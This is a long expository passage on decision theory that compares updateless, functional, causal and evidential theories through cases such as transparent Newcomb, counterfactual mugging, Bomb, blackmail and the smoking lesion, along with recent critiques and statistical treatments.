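Caution protects the agent when its estimate of the danger is badly wrong, but gains nothing over an accurate estimate. In the mostly safe worlds, caution loses a lot of reward. The levers differ by 0.4 per pull, so a regret of 39.6 equals the loss from pulling the worse lever 99 times. Although the better lever was almost never a trap, the typical infra-Bayesian agent seems to have tried it about once, worked out that it was better, and avoided it from then on in case it was a trap.

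## Choosing an act or choosing a rule for acting

An infra-Bayesian agent looks for the best *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make, rather than the best act. The heater program's policy is "on" at 12 degrees, "off" at 25 degrees, and so on for every temperature it could read. Most decision theorists ask which act is best given what the agent has seen, and treat a good policy as a list of such acts. The two methods usually agree, but they can disagree when something in the world depends on what the agent *would* do after a certain observation, because that can affect the agent whether or not it ever makes the observation.

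A policy can take into account evidence that arrives later. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* imagines someone who expected to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. He argues that a theory that judges choices by her earlier probabilities would have her eat the avocado. Demski replies that one of her available policies is to eat whichever she turns out to prefer. If she had put the chance of preferring avocado at 60%, a policy of always eating avocado would get her the sandwich she prefers 60% of the time, while a policy of tasting both and then choosing would get it every time. So her earlier probabilities already favour eating hummus if she finds that she prefers it.

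### Boxes the agent can see into

Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only box B on seeing it full, and she is right 99% of the time. The agent may see a full box or an empty one and can respond to each in two ways, so she has four policies:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected payoff |
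|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only box B | Take only box B | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only box B | $10,010 |

The first policy is the best. But suppose she sees that the box is full before she chooses. Taking both boxes now gets her $1,001,000, and taking one gets her $1,000,000. Under EDT, as under CDT, she should take both, because once she has seen the million, her choice is no longer evidence about it. Under FDT she should take only the full box and forgo the $1,000.

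Schwarz agrees that people who take one box here mostly leave with $1 million and people who take both mostly leave with $1,000. He still thinks taking both is rational, because it gets a person $1,000 more whatever she sees. He considers this one of several situations in which it pays to be irrational.

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure. You are stranded in the desert, and a selfish driver who is good at reading people will take you to the city only if he predicts that you will pay him on arrival. In the comments on *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a forum post from 2010, the utilities are 10 for a free rescue, 9 for a rescue you pay for, and 0 for staying in the desert. Once you are in the city, you are comparing 9 with 10, so you keep your money. But your policy also affects whether you get a ride. If the driver's predictions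 are right with probability *q*, a policy of paying is worth 9*q*, and a policy of not paying is worth 10(1 − *q*), because you then get a ride only when he misjudges you. Paying is the better policy if he is right more than about 53% of the time.

### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker who pays has at least survived. In 2009 Vladimir Nesov, who also came up with the chicken rule, posted a case in which the person who pays gains nothing. A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would have paid her $100 on tails. If it lands tails, she asks you for the $100. She explains all this to you only after the coin has landed tails.

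Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs you $100 and refusing costs nothing. You will never meet the predictor again, so you can't make the money back later.

Nobody who hands over the $100 gets anything for it, because the $10,000 goes only to people whose coin landed heads, and they never have to pay. Among people whose coin landed tails, those who refuse are richer. People who would pay are richer on average only if you include those whose coin landed heads, and you already know you aren't one of them. Under both CDT and EDT, you should refuse. You have a reason to pay only if you give weight to a possibility you know didn't happen.

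### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) does this in every case. An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before any observations come in. An ordinary Bayesian agent revises its prior when it observes something and then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. A UDT agent never revises the prior for the purpose of choosing. In Dai's first version, it works roughly like this:

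1. It has a list of possible worlds, each described as a program, with a fixed weight for each.
2. When it receives an observation, it considers each action it could return in response.
3. For each action, it estimates how every one of the worlds would turn out if that were its response to that observation.
4. It multiplies the utilities by the fixed weights, adds them up, and returns the action with the highest total.

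The observation still matters because the response to it affects the outcome only in some worlds. The other worlds add the same amount to every total. In the umbrella case, what the walker does on seeing dark clouds makes no difference on mornings with a clear sky, so UDT and ordinary updating lead to the same choice. In the mugging, her response to "the coin landed tails, please pay" also determines what the predictor does when the coin lands heads, so both worlds count and she pays.

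FDT similarly evaluates a response to an observation without first revising the agent's probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein had listed policy selection and logical counterfactuals as the two recent insights that pointed to a better theory.

UDT still requires somebody to decide what depends on the agent's response. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem. It argues that a lesion that makes people smoke must already have written part of their decision program, whereas UDT assumes that no part has been written in advance. A reader who liked the post said that changing the problem to get the right answer "seems like cheating".

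Dai found a flaw in his first version and corrected it in 2010. Suppose a predictor copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy sees its own number and picks A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they pick different letters and nothing if they pick the same one. A copy that sees "1" and compares its two actions finds that A is better if the other copy picks B, and B is better if the other copy picks A, but it has no reason to expect either. If it breaks the tie alphabetically, so does the other copy, and both pick A and get nothing.

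The corrected version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy and then looks up the action for the number it has seen. The policies "1 → A, 2 → B" and "1 → B, 2 → A" both earn $10 for each copy. The copies must choose the same one, so they check the policies in the same fixed order and keep the first of the best. Some readers pointed out that the first version would also succeed if it started with the right belief about what the other copy does, but then the designer would have solved the problem for it. Choosing actions one observation at a time is enough when the effect of each response doesn't depend on the agent's other responses, but in this problem it does.

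In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski precisely defines success for UDT as the highest expected utility according to the agent's own prior. He explains this with game trees, in which each branching point is a move by the player or by chance. Game theorists often require a strategy to be the best one from every point the player could reach. Under UDT, a strategy only has to be the best one from the start. Demski says this standard is enough for games with one player but doesn't cover games with several players or uncertainty about mathematics.

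One argument for judging from the start is that a plan which is rational to adopt should also be rational to carry out. Schwarz replies that this intuition assumes that being able to choose a whole plan doesn't change your options, but it can when a predictor is involved. Someone who controls two choices at once can get more out of whatever the predictor has left her, but the predictor has probably left her less.

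### A bomb in plain view

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case he calls Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb there because the simulation took the right-hand box. She would not have put it there if the simulation had taken the left-hand box. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your choice.

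According to MacAskill, FDT implies that you should take the box with the bomb. If your decision function output "left", the simulation would have gone left too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. If you always go left, you pay nothing and burn to death in only one case in a trillion trillion. If you always go right, you pay $100 nearly every time. So going left is the better policy unless you consider burning to death worse than losing about a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

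MacAskill thinks this breaks a rule that any decision theory should respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you know exactly what situation you are in and what each action will get you, you should take the action that gets you the most. Paying the driver in the city and paying the mugger also break it, but neither looks as bad as burning to death to save $100 in a world you know you aren't in.

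Demski defends going left. He compares someone who sees the bomb and complains to a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, then says the bet was irrational. He adds that a description of a decision problem should always say how agents come to be in it. The description of Bomb includes the predictor's error rate, so it also covers all the cases where there is no bomb, and he thinks a policy should be judged on those as well.

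The comparison with the gambler is incomplete because she made her choice before she knew the result and now only has to accept it, while the person looking at the bomb can still choose to lose only $100. Demski's standard explains why that person would have wanted, beforehand, to be someone who goes left. MacAskill can accept this and still ask why she should go left now.

Another commenter pointed out that the story leaves out what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left-hand box, you can follow the policy "left if it's empty, right if there's a bomb". The simulation then goes left, so the box is nearly always empty. In the one case where the predictor errs, you see the bomb, go right and live. UDT and common sense lead to the same choice in this version. If the simulation saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation, and going left might save the real you $100.

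But a selfish person could still reason her way to the right-hand box. If she is the simulation, she will vanish whatever she does, and if she is real, going left will kill her. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to complete histories of the world, and a history doesn't indicate which of two identical people is "me". The commenter thought this was a problem for applying UDT to humans, who plausibly have such values, but not for AI systems, which nobody needs to build that way.

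In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog imagines that everyone is in a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes you only if he predicts that, thirty years later, you will cut off your own leg for no benefit. Waking up is very good for you, so the best policy is to be someone who cuts off the leg. But thirty years later you are already awake, and cutting it off can't make that any more certain. Bentham's Bulldog also stipulates that the predictor's simulations aren't conscious, so you know from being conscious that you aren't one of them.

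### Procreation

In these cases a predictor has studied the agent, but Schwarz's Procreation, described earlier, has no predictor. The man in that case makes himself miserable by having children because he believes his father followed FDT in the same choice. Schwarz uses the case to show that FDT considers more than the effects of the agent's own dispositions. An engineer who wanted to build a successful agent might care how others would react to its dispositions, but would have no reason to make it act as if it had influenced its father.

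A commenter on Schwarz's post tried to show that the case is impossible. If the father faced exactly the same choice, then he had children because *his* father had faced it too, and so on back. The line must begin with a man whose father didn't face this choice. That man has no reason to make himself miserable, so he has no children, and none of his descendants exist.

The reply works only if the beliefs in the story are true for every generation. The first man in the line might wrongly believe that his father was in the same position and so have children, and the case can then arise as described. Schwarz also said that he hadn't meant the connection between father and son to be perfect. He couldn't see even a statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in this case.

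A follower of FDT can say that the theory gets its followers into existence, which they value more than the happiness they lose. That counts in the theory's favour only for an agent who judges her choice as if it were still undecided whether she will exist. The man in the story was never in that position, whereas the mugger's victim at least had a time before the coin toss when she could have wanted to be someone who pays.

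Schwarz would rather test a theory by how well its followers do in each decision problem they face, however they came to face it. By that measure, selfish followers of CDT usually do better than selfish followers of FDT. He admits he can't prove his test is the right one.

### Refusing a blackmailer who has already struck

In 2026 the essay *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argued that the two sides were avoiding their real disagreement. In its central example, a near-perfect predictor knows an embarrassing secret of yours and threatens to publish it unless you pay $100. Making the threat leaves him slightly worse off, and he wouldn't have made it unless he had predicted that you would pay. Nearly everyone agrees that, before any threat arrives, it would be good to become someone who refuses to pay. But suppose you had no chance to do so, because you are an AI that somebody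 switched on a moment ago.

Suppose publication would cost you *L* dollars and the blackmailer is right with probability *r*. Someone who would pay loses 100*r* dollars on average, and someone who would refuse loses (1 − *r*)*L* dollars. Refusing is the better policy if *L* is below $9,900 at 99% accuracy, or below $150 at 60% accuracy. Once the threat has arrived, though, paying is cheaper whenever *L* is above $100.

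The essay finds three ways to make sense of refusing in that situation:

- *Other branches are real.* You live in a branch of reality where the blackmailer struck, but there are other branches, and your refusal means that fewer of your counterparts face a threat.
- *The past changes.* There is only one reality, and by refusing you make it the case that he never threatened you.
- *You may be the abstract computation.* What is deciding might be the mathematical procedure that the blackmailer consulted, before it is settled whether anyone threatens anyone.

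The essay objects that each of these is a claim about what exists, and that defenders of FDT rarely say which one they hold, though its author finds something close to them plausible. The essay sets aside cases where the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation of you, since you could then refuse simply because you might be the simulation.

Several commenters denied that any such claim is necessary. One pointed out that people use probabilities without believing in parallel universes, and that a follower of CDT also considers acts she isn't going to perform. The essay had already addressed the second point. A follower of CDT imagines acting differently in her situation, but she doesn't imagine that the situation might never have arisen. Another commenter suggested that an agent could hold ordinary beliefs and count an act as good if it belongs to the most successful strategy. The essay's author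 asked in what sense refusing is successful for an AI that somebody is already blackmailing. A programmer could build the commenter's standard into an AI, but the standard gives someone who doesn't already accept it no reason to refuse.

A third commenter compared refusing to poker, where a player following the best mixed strategy may roll dice to decide whether to fold. According to the commenter, she follows the roll even if raising has a higher expected value, and nobody thinks this requires strange metaphysics. The comparison is mistaken because, in equilibrium, a player mixes two moves only when they have the same expected value. She therefore gives up nothing by following the roll, while someone who refuses the blackmailer gives up *L* − $100.

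*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* treats the reason to stick to a good policy as separate from decision theory and more like cooperating with your past self. This may work for a person who has thought about such cases before, but a one-second-old AI has no past self to cooperate with.

### Soares and the impossible city

Of the people who defend refusing, Soares has probably explained his reasoning most explicitly. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), he says the homeowner with the termite letter should act as though she doesn't yet know whether her situation is consistent, rather than reason from the fact that she is holding the letter. If the house is sound and she refuses to pay, an accurate predictor would not have sent the letter, so her refusal makes it impossible to get the letter when the house is sound. Soares thinks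 all decisions work like this. A program that searches for the best action is built so that returning any other action would be a contradiction.

Soares (2022), in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, applies this to the hitchhiker and denies that by paying he turns down a guaranteed payoff. When a critic tells him that he could keep his money now that he has reached the city, he answers that "in the city without paying" isn't one of the possibilities, because if the driver predicts accurately, people who don't pay die in the desert. He compares the problem to being offered a cookie or a bonk on the head and told that you will choose the bonk. Choosing the cookie would make that information false, so you can't compare the two until you're told what happens in that case. In the hitchhiker problem, you are told what happens to people who don't pay.

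Real drivers make mistakes, so Soares divides the problem into cases. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the driver reasons correctly about you and a 5% chance that his prediction is no better than a coin toss. With the utilities used above, being a payer gains you 9 in the first case. In the second, you lose 1 if you get a ride, which happens half the time. On average you gain 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 0.5 × 1 = 8.525, so you should pay. Soares argues that anyone who disagrees with him must therefore disagree about the case where the driver is perfectly accurate.

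Carlsmith, to whom Soares addressed these notes, objected that someone at the cash machine could say, "If I don't pay, then the driver was wrong about me, and that is the case where I shouldn't pay." Soares replied that this person is imagining that she controls whether the driver is accurate, which she doesn't. On his view, she should hold the driver's accuracy fixed and let her location vary, even though she remembers the drive and is surer that she is in the city than that the driver never errs. Carlsmith suggested that a critic might call this reasoning "flat out metaphysically wrong", which would be worse than turning down a guaranteed payoff. Soares accepted that this was a valid objection to his actual view, unlike the one about guaranteed payoffs. He made the same charge against CDT, which he thinks treats contradictions as though they could happen.

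Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, argued that in some sense you can control events that came before you, and called this a "wild and disorienting fact". Soares instead attributes the control to the simple procedure he uses to make decisions, which also appears in the predictor's reasoning and controls what comes after each place where it appears. He doesn't think that he, with all his memories and habits, controls the past. So his view combines the second and third readings in the essay's list.

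His argument from contradictions doesn't extend to counterfactual mugging. The predictor asks for $100 on tails whether or not you would pay, so refusing doesn't contradict anything you have observed or make the tails world impossible. It affects only what would have happened on heads. To have a reason to pay, you need a further assumption, such as that the heads world is real or that you might be the computation the predictor consults there.

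### Dai's reply

In reply to the essay, Dai pointed out that his first post on UDT, in 2009, had stated its metaphysics openly. It described a decision-maker that is a program and cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures. By default, the post assumed the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure physically exists. It also allowed for an agent that has preferences about mathematical structures even if those structures don't exist. The essay calls a similar move a formal trick, on the grounds that people don't really care about things they believe to be unreal.

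Dai agreed that the presentation of FDT had played all this down. He said he knew of no strong argument for FDT over UDT, and suspected that FDT had become better known mostly because it appeared in an academic paper and Yudkowsky favoured it.

Dai also saw a limit to his own answer. If all possible worlds exist, it makes sense not to discard the ones you don't observe, because somebody lives in them. But Dai said "it seemingly makes no sense to think that all impossible possible worlds exist". This becomes a problem when an agent has to set aside a mathematical fact it has learned.

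### A coin made of mathematics

Suppose the mugger uses the twentieth decimal digit of pi instead of a coin toss, and neither of you knows the digit when she sets up the game. If it is odd, she will give you $10,000, provided that you would have paid her $100 had it been even. You both then work out that the digit is 6, and she asks for the $100.

When you didn't know the digit, you would have given it about a 50% chance of being odd, so a policy of paying was worth the same $4,950 as before. But pi is the same in every branch of reality, so the digit could never have been odd. Dai says that UDT 1.1 and the version before it do update on mathematical facts. An agent that follows either version and can work out the digit gives no weight to the world where the digit is odd, so it refuses to pay. A later version, UDT 2, was meant to fix this, but Dai doesn't find it very satisfying.

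In the discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, the essay's author suggested treating a calculation as one more experience that could mislead you. You seem to remember working out that the digit is even, but you might be wrong, or you might be a version of yourself that the mugger is imagining with a false belief about pi. This avoids impossible worlds, but it gives you a reason to pay only if you think the chance of being in such a position is at least 1 in 101, since $10,000 is a hundred times $100. Anyone can check the twentieth digit of pi far more reliably than that. Another commenter objected that the agent has to suppose its own thinking has failed, which makes for poor hypotheticals. This was also the trouble with the agent that learned about a grocery store by imagining that its hardware had broken.

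An agent could instead go back to the probabilities it had before it did the calculation, but it has to decide how far back to go. To understand the offer, it must still know what pi is and that 10,000 is more than 100. The digit follows from the definition of pi by ordinary arithmetic, so the agent has to keep both and ignore one of their consequences. The early prices in a logical induction market might serve as a prior, since the traders have worked out very little by then. The agent would need prices from before the traders have worked out the digit, but if it goes back too far, the prices may be wrong about much simpler things, and it will act on those mistakes permanently.

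Ordinary coins raise the same question. In the original mugging, paying is worthwhile if the prior probability of heads is above 1 in 101. Suppose two programs both know the coin landed tails. One learned this a second after it started running, and the other's designers wrote it into its prior. Under UDT, the first program pays the $100 and the second refuses, although they now know the same things and face the same request. A designer could make them agree by having the second program ignore some of the knowledge built into its prior. But a prior that contains less knowledge also gives more weight to strange worlds, such as ones where an unseen predictor rewards agents for *refusing* to pay muggers, and the agent can't use anything it learns later to dismiss those worlds.

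In a philosopher's example, the story provides the prior. Demski can call going left in Bomb optimal because the problem includes the predictor's error rate. A machine working in the world doesn't receive such a description, so its designers have to choose its prior, and its choices will depend on that prior.

An agent that could set aside the right mathematical facts would do better in some of the earlier problems. In Agent Simulates Predictor, it could adopt the policy of taking one box whatever its simulation of the predictor shows, and a predictor who worked this out would fill the box. In the game where two players write down numbers, it could write 5 even after working out that the person will write 9, and a person who knew this would have no reason to write 9. But the agent must still rely on its calculations when it checks whether a bridge will bear its weight, and no version of UDT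 yet has a satisfactory rule for deciding which calculations to set aside.

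## The distinctions a precise procedure forces, and whether philosophers had missed them

Dai's two versions of updateless decision theory are hard to tell apart in ordinary prose, because "do what you would have wanted to do in advance" describes both. But when a predictor gives two copies of an agent different numbers, one version earns them $10 each and the other earns them nothing. Differences like this appear whenever someone turns a rule for choosing into a program, because the program has to settle details that the rule leaves open, and it can settle them in more than one way. For example, "choose the act with the best effects" doesn't specify what counts as an act, which variable to alter, what to do with an observation or how to break a tie.

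Yudkowsky and Soares introduce FDT as CDT with a different variable to intervene on, but they list a second change when they compare the two formulas. Instead of conditioning on what she observes, as a CDT agent does, an FDT agent intervenes on the variable for her function's output on that observation. In a footnote, they add that their preferred version compares policies rather than actions. FDT therefore differs from CDT in up to three ways, and a case in which FDT agents end up richer doesn't show which of these differences was responsible.

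### Eight theories or two

In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Carlsmith asked for a case where FDT and an updateless EDT disagree. He had been treating FDT as "updateless CDT", and it turned out that the MIRI researchers didn't fully agree on what the name covered. Demski thought FDT need not be updateless, and that the updating kind was basically timeless decision theory. Bensinger thought the name was never meant to stretch that far. Garrabrant then proposed a grid with three independent choices:

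- whether the agent thinks of herself as a physical object or as an algorithm;
- whether she reads "if" causally or evidentially;
- whether or not she updates on her observations before choosing.

Garrabrant called the question of whether an agent should identify with an object or an algorithm "the one people are being stupid about". MIRI's circle largely favoured not updating, but disagreed about whether to reason causally or evidentially. Garrabrant suspected that the causal-evidential question might stop making sense once an agent correctly identifies with its algorithm. According to Bensinger, the FDT paper was meant to be neutral on that question but failed to make this clear.

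The grid has eight cells, and the table shows what an agent in each one does in three earlier cases: the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the termite letter, and counterfactual mugging after the coin lands tails. It assumes perfect predictors and an agent who can't tell in advance what she will do.

| What she alters | "If" | Updates? | Copy | Termite letter | Mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
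| Her act | Causal | Yes | Defects | Refuses | Refuses |
| Her act | Causal | No | Defects | Refuses | Refuses |
| Her act | Evidential | Yes | Cooperates | Pays | Refuses |
| Her act | Evidential | No | Cooperates | Refuses | Pays |
| Her algorithm's output | Causal | Yes | Cooperates | Depends | Refuses |
| Her algorithm's output | Causal | No | Cooperates | Refuses | Pays |
| Her algorithm's output | Evidential | Yes | Cooperates | Pays | Refuses |
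| Her algorithm's output | Evidential | No | Cooperates | Refuses | Pays |

The eight cells produce at most four patterns of behaviour. An evidential agent behaves the same here whether she alters her act or her algorithm's output, because her act is already evidence about her copies. An updateless EDT agent also behaves like an updateless FDT agent here, which is why Carlsmith's question was hard to answer. Demski pointed him to Troll Bridge, a case that separates them.

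The entry "Depends" comes from a choice that the grid leaves out: whether the homeowner updates on the letter before or after she alters her function's output. If she updates first, she holds the probability of termites fixed while altering the output, and she refuses to pay. If she alters the output first and then takes the letter as given, she pays, because there can't be termites if her function outputs "pay" and the letter still arrives. In English, both procedures could be described as "taking the letter into account". The order matters here because the letter depends on the function's output. It doesn't matter for a CDT agent, whose act comes after the letter and can't affect whether it was sent.

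The row for a causal agent who alters her act and doesn't update depends on another choice, since the table assumes that she alters what she does now. If she instead altered a policy she already held when the predictor examined her, she would pay the mugger, and "updateless CDT" would look much more like FDT, as Carlsmith had thought.

Demski divided the algorithm side in two, which makes twelve cells. An agent may choose one action for all her copies or a whole policy. Someone who accepts that she controls her copies can handle Newcomb's problem and still be baffled by the version with transparent boxes, where the predictor responds to what she *would* do on seeing a full box. Carlsmith asked what separates an agent who updates but evaluates policies from one who doesn't update at all. Demski answered with counterfactual mugging, where only the agent who doesn't update has a reason to pay.

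Demski considered only the algorithm question settled among people who had thought about it much. He had at times believed that updatelessness was doomed and that there must be some other reason to pay the mugger. He also doubted that a realistic agent has a prior to go back to, rather than just a series of partly coherent states of belief.

As a rough illustration, Bensinger said that MIRI researchers might group ten decision algorithms into about eight theories, and a philosopher into about two. But he also said that philosophers have interpreted CDT and EDT in dozens of ways and still call each of them one theory. So the two groups differ partly in what they name as a separate theory, and the table gives some reason to use fewer names.

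### The smoking lesion, written out in full

Some distinctions appear only when someone specifies every input for a problem. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion makes people love smoking, and Yudkowsky and Soares had to choose where to represent that love in their model. They put it in the utility function, so an agent with the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and an agent without it at −$1.

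The agent then must not know her own preferences. If she knew that she valued smoking at $1,000, she would know she had the lesion, and the tickle defence would apply. So she has to calculate with preferences she can't inspect. She also needs two decision functions in her model, one for each set of preferences, and the lesion determines which one produces her action.

Suppose she does have the lesion. Let *p* be her probability that she has it, and *q* her probability that the function for people who dislike smoking would output "smoke". Altering the output of the function she is actually running doesn't change *p*:

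- Smoke: *p* × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)
- Abstain: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

Smoking is better by *p* × $1,000, so she smokes. If *p* is 20%, the advantage is only $200, because she thinks there is an 80% chance that the function she is working through doesn't control what she does.

An EDT agent abstains from smoking because the statistics link smoking to cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that these statistics would be false in a population of EDT agents, because everyone would abstain and there would be no link between smoking and the lesion. If a fifth of the population had the lesion, 20.6% of the population would get cancer, and there would be no smokers for comparison. For the statistics to be true, the agent has to live among people who decide in some other way, and the agent must not know that they do.

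Correcting her beliefs doesn't help for long. Suppose everyone in this population believed that smoking and the lesion were unrelated. Those with the lesion would smoke, to gain $1,000, and those without it would abstain, to avoid losing $1. Smoking would then be a perfect sign of the lesion, so disbelief in the link would create it, just as belief in the link destroys it. The usual story avoids this trouble because it leaves out whose decisions produced the statistics.

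Eells saw that the problem is contrived before Yudkowsky and Soares did, and they credit him. He objected in 1984 that a full statement of the problem requires people to choose without knowing their own desires.

### Two treatments from statistics

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. The paper uses structural equations, which set each variable equal to some function of its direct causes and an "error term" that stands for every other influence on it. It represents an agent as one complete set of error terms. Sjölander adds one variable for the decision theory the agent follows and another for the agent's model of the world, so that the agent's beliefs and the facts have separate symbols. Sjölander criticises works including *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Soares co-wrote, for not explaining how beliefs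 and facts are related.

In these equations, what someone who follows EDT or CDT does depends only on her theory and her model. Unless the lesion affects one of those, it can't affect whether she smokes. For the lesion to influence smoking, the population must therefore include people who follow neither theory.

Sjölander also complains that philosophers call one theory better than another without saying how they measure this. Sjölander proposes measuring a theory by the average utility a population would get if a policy-maker could make everyone follow it. Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT on this measure if agents have correct models and a theory affects their welfare only through their acts. A third theory, which Sjölander calls personal decision theory, tells each agent to maximise her own expected utility instead of the population's average, and it does best of all.

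This example applies the measure to Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs and assumes that a fifth of people have the lesion. If everyone abstains, the average gain from smoking is zero. Under CDT in Sjölander's sense, everyone smokes, including those who dislike it, and the average gain is 0.2 × $1,000 − 0.8 × $1 = $199.20. Under personal decision theory, only those who enjoy smoking do it, and the average gain is $200.

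The proof is unsurprising, because an agent with a correct personal model knows exactly what each act would bring her, and she can't be beaten if she picks the better one. The CDT that philosophers defend also uses the agent's information about her own case. Sjölander found no clear statement of this idea but suspects that some of them had it in mind all along.

Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption, because following a theory can affect the prediction as well as the act. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing prediction if the agent follows CDT rather than EDT. Making everyone follow CDT rather than EDT gives each person an extra $1,000 but costs her Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so EDT scores higher if Δ is above 0.1 percentage points. If the predictor looks only at nationality, Δ is zero and CDT scores higher.

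A rule that randomises can beat both. Suppose the predictor can see how likely someone is to take both boxes and predicts whichever choice is more likely. A person who takes both with a probability of 49% always finds box B full and averages $1,000,490.

The policy-maker changes people's theories before the predictor examines them, whereas *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) considers someone who is already looking at the boxes. Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, lists thirteen conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem, several of which writers seldom state. The chooser must have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier thoughts could influence the prediction. The predictor must also be equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both.

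The predictor must be accurate about each choice, not just right 99% of the time overall. If 99% of people take both boxes, a predictor who always expects two-boxing is right 99% of the time, yet everyone who takes one box finds it empty. The philosopher Isaac Levi had raised this distinction in 1975.

Neal also requires that nothing the chooser knows, including any inclination she notices while deliberating, should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy given her choice. This rules out the tickle defence.

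Neal argues that a real experiment could meet these conditions closely enough with present technology. The predictor would use ordinary statistical patterns and need only be accurate enough for EDT to favour one box. With the usual prizes, that means being right slightly more than half the time. Neal thinks it is rational to take both boxes in such an experiment. Near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the chooser's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the chooser can't tell whether she is the simulation, so her choice may cause the million to be there. Suppose she gives this a probability of one half and cares only about how much the real chooser gets. Taking one box then gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. CDT now favours one box, and Neal concludes that CDT is right in both situations.

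That conclusion holds only if there is no other way to predict almost perfectly. This is plausible for people but false for a short program, because someone can prove what it will output without simulating anything like a train of thought. Neal's conditions restrict the standard problem to human choosers, so they exclude the agents MIRI cared about most.

The two papers can support opposite advice about the same predictor without contradicting each other. Suppose a questionnaire makes the predictor 20 percentage points more likely to expect two-boxing from followers of CDT than from followers of EDT. Having everyone follow EDT before the questionnaire is worth $199,000 a person by Sjölander's measure, but Neal's argument implies that someone who has already filled it in should take both boxes.

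### Which options does an agent have?

All these treatments assume that the agent has a list of options. Soares and Fallenstein raised the problem of where that list comes from, using the example of a circuit that turned itself into a radio, but then set it aside. Schwarz's *Objects of Choice* (2020) addresses it as a problem for decision theory in general.

Suppose you find a bush and think there is a 70% chance that its berries are blueberries and a 30% chance that they are poisonous. Eating a blueberry has a utility of 1 and being poisoned has a utility of −100. Eating a berry then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 100 = −29.3, so you shouldn't. But the berries are in fact blueberries, so eating a blueberry is something you can do. If your list of options includes "I eat a blueberry", that option has an expected utility of 1. Both EDT and CDT then wrongly recommend eating, because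 supposing that you eat a blueberry rules out poison under either theory's reading of "if".

So an option mustn't contain information that the agent lacks. One way to ensure this is to require that she could become certain of the option merely by deciding on it. But the options must also be detailed enough to distinguish everything she can do, and these two requirements conflict. Richard Jeffrey described a marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and to the quirks of his rifle, and who in effect chooses among thousands of ways of holding his body. "I aim at the target" doesn't distinguish them. A description of the exact forces in his joints would distinguish them, but he doesn't think in those terms and couldn't become certain of such a description just by deciding.

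Some philosophers have replied that the real options are decisions or intentions, not bodily movements. Schwarz answers that the same difficulty arises for intentions, since the marksman can't describe thousands of slightly different ones either. Jeffrey suggested treating a choice as an assignment of probabilities to the things one might end up doing. That fits the marksman well, but it doesn't explain which assignments are open to him, given what he believes.

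Schwarz proposes that a model of an agent should include a set of basic options that don't describe anything. They work like labels, much as a robot's controller can send a motor a command that doesn't describe how the wheels will turn. This suits a machine, because a designer who listed every setting of the circuit's switches would have included the ones that made it a radio, even without thinking of a radio. The machine would still have to learn what each setting does.

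Another of Schwarz's cases resembles the cosmic ray problem. You get a reward if you close your eyes by accident and a punishment if you close them on purpose, so you decide to keep them open. If they close anyway, it will probably be by accident, which makes "I close my eyes" look like an excellent option. Yudkowsky and Soares used the cosmic ray problem against EDT and said that CDT agents escape it. Schwarz thinks CDT also gets the eyes case wrong if the option is listed as "close" instead of "close on purpose". He notes that Paul Weirich discussed a similar example in 1983.

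### Had philosophers missed these distinctions?

In the *MIRI/OP exchange*, Garrabrant said that most decision theorists hadn't really considered the view that "I am an algorithm". *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* similarly says that academics had long been working toward these ideas but never fully reached them, because the ideas need metaphysics, and decision theory and metaphysics are separate fields within philosophy.

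The general claim that philosophers had missed such distinctions is wrong. Levi, Eells and Weirich had each identified a hidden assumption decades earlier. Brian Skyrms had argued by 1980 that a rational agent can be unsure of her own beliefs and desires, as the smoking lesion problem requires.

Philosophers had also anticipated much of the grid. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier held that a disposition to choose is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other. Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory has a similar aim. In 2010 Christopher Meacham proposed that an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do, which is close to choosing without updating. The essay points to a footnote in Meacham's paper about how much knowledge the agent should set aside, a problem still unsolved in UDT. Spohn, as described earlier, put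 the sources of the decision into the causal model.

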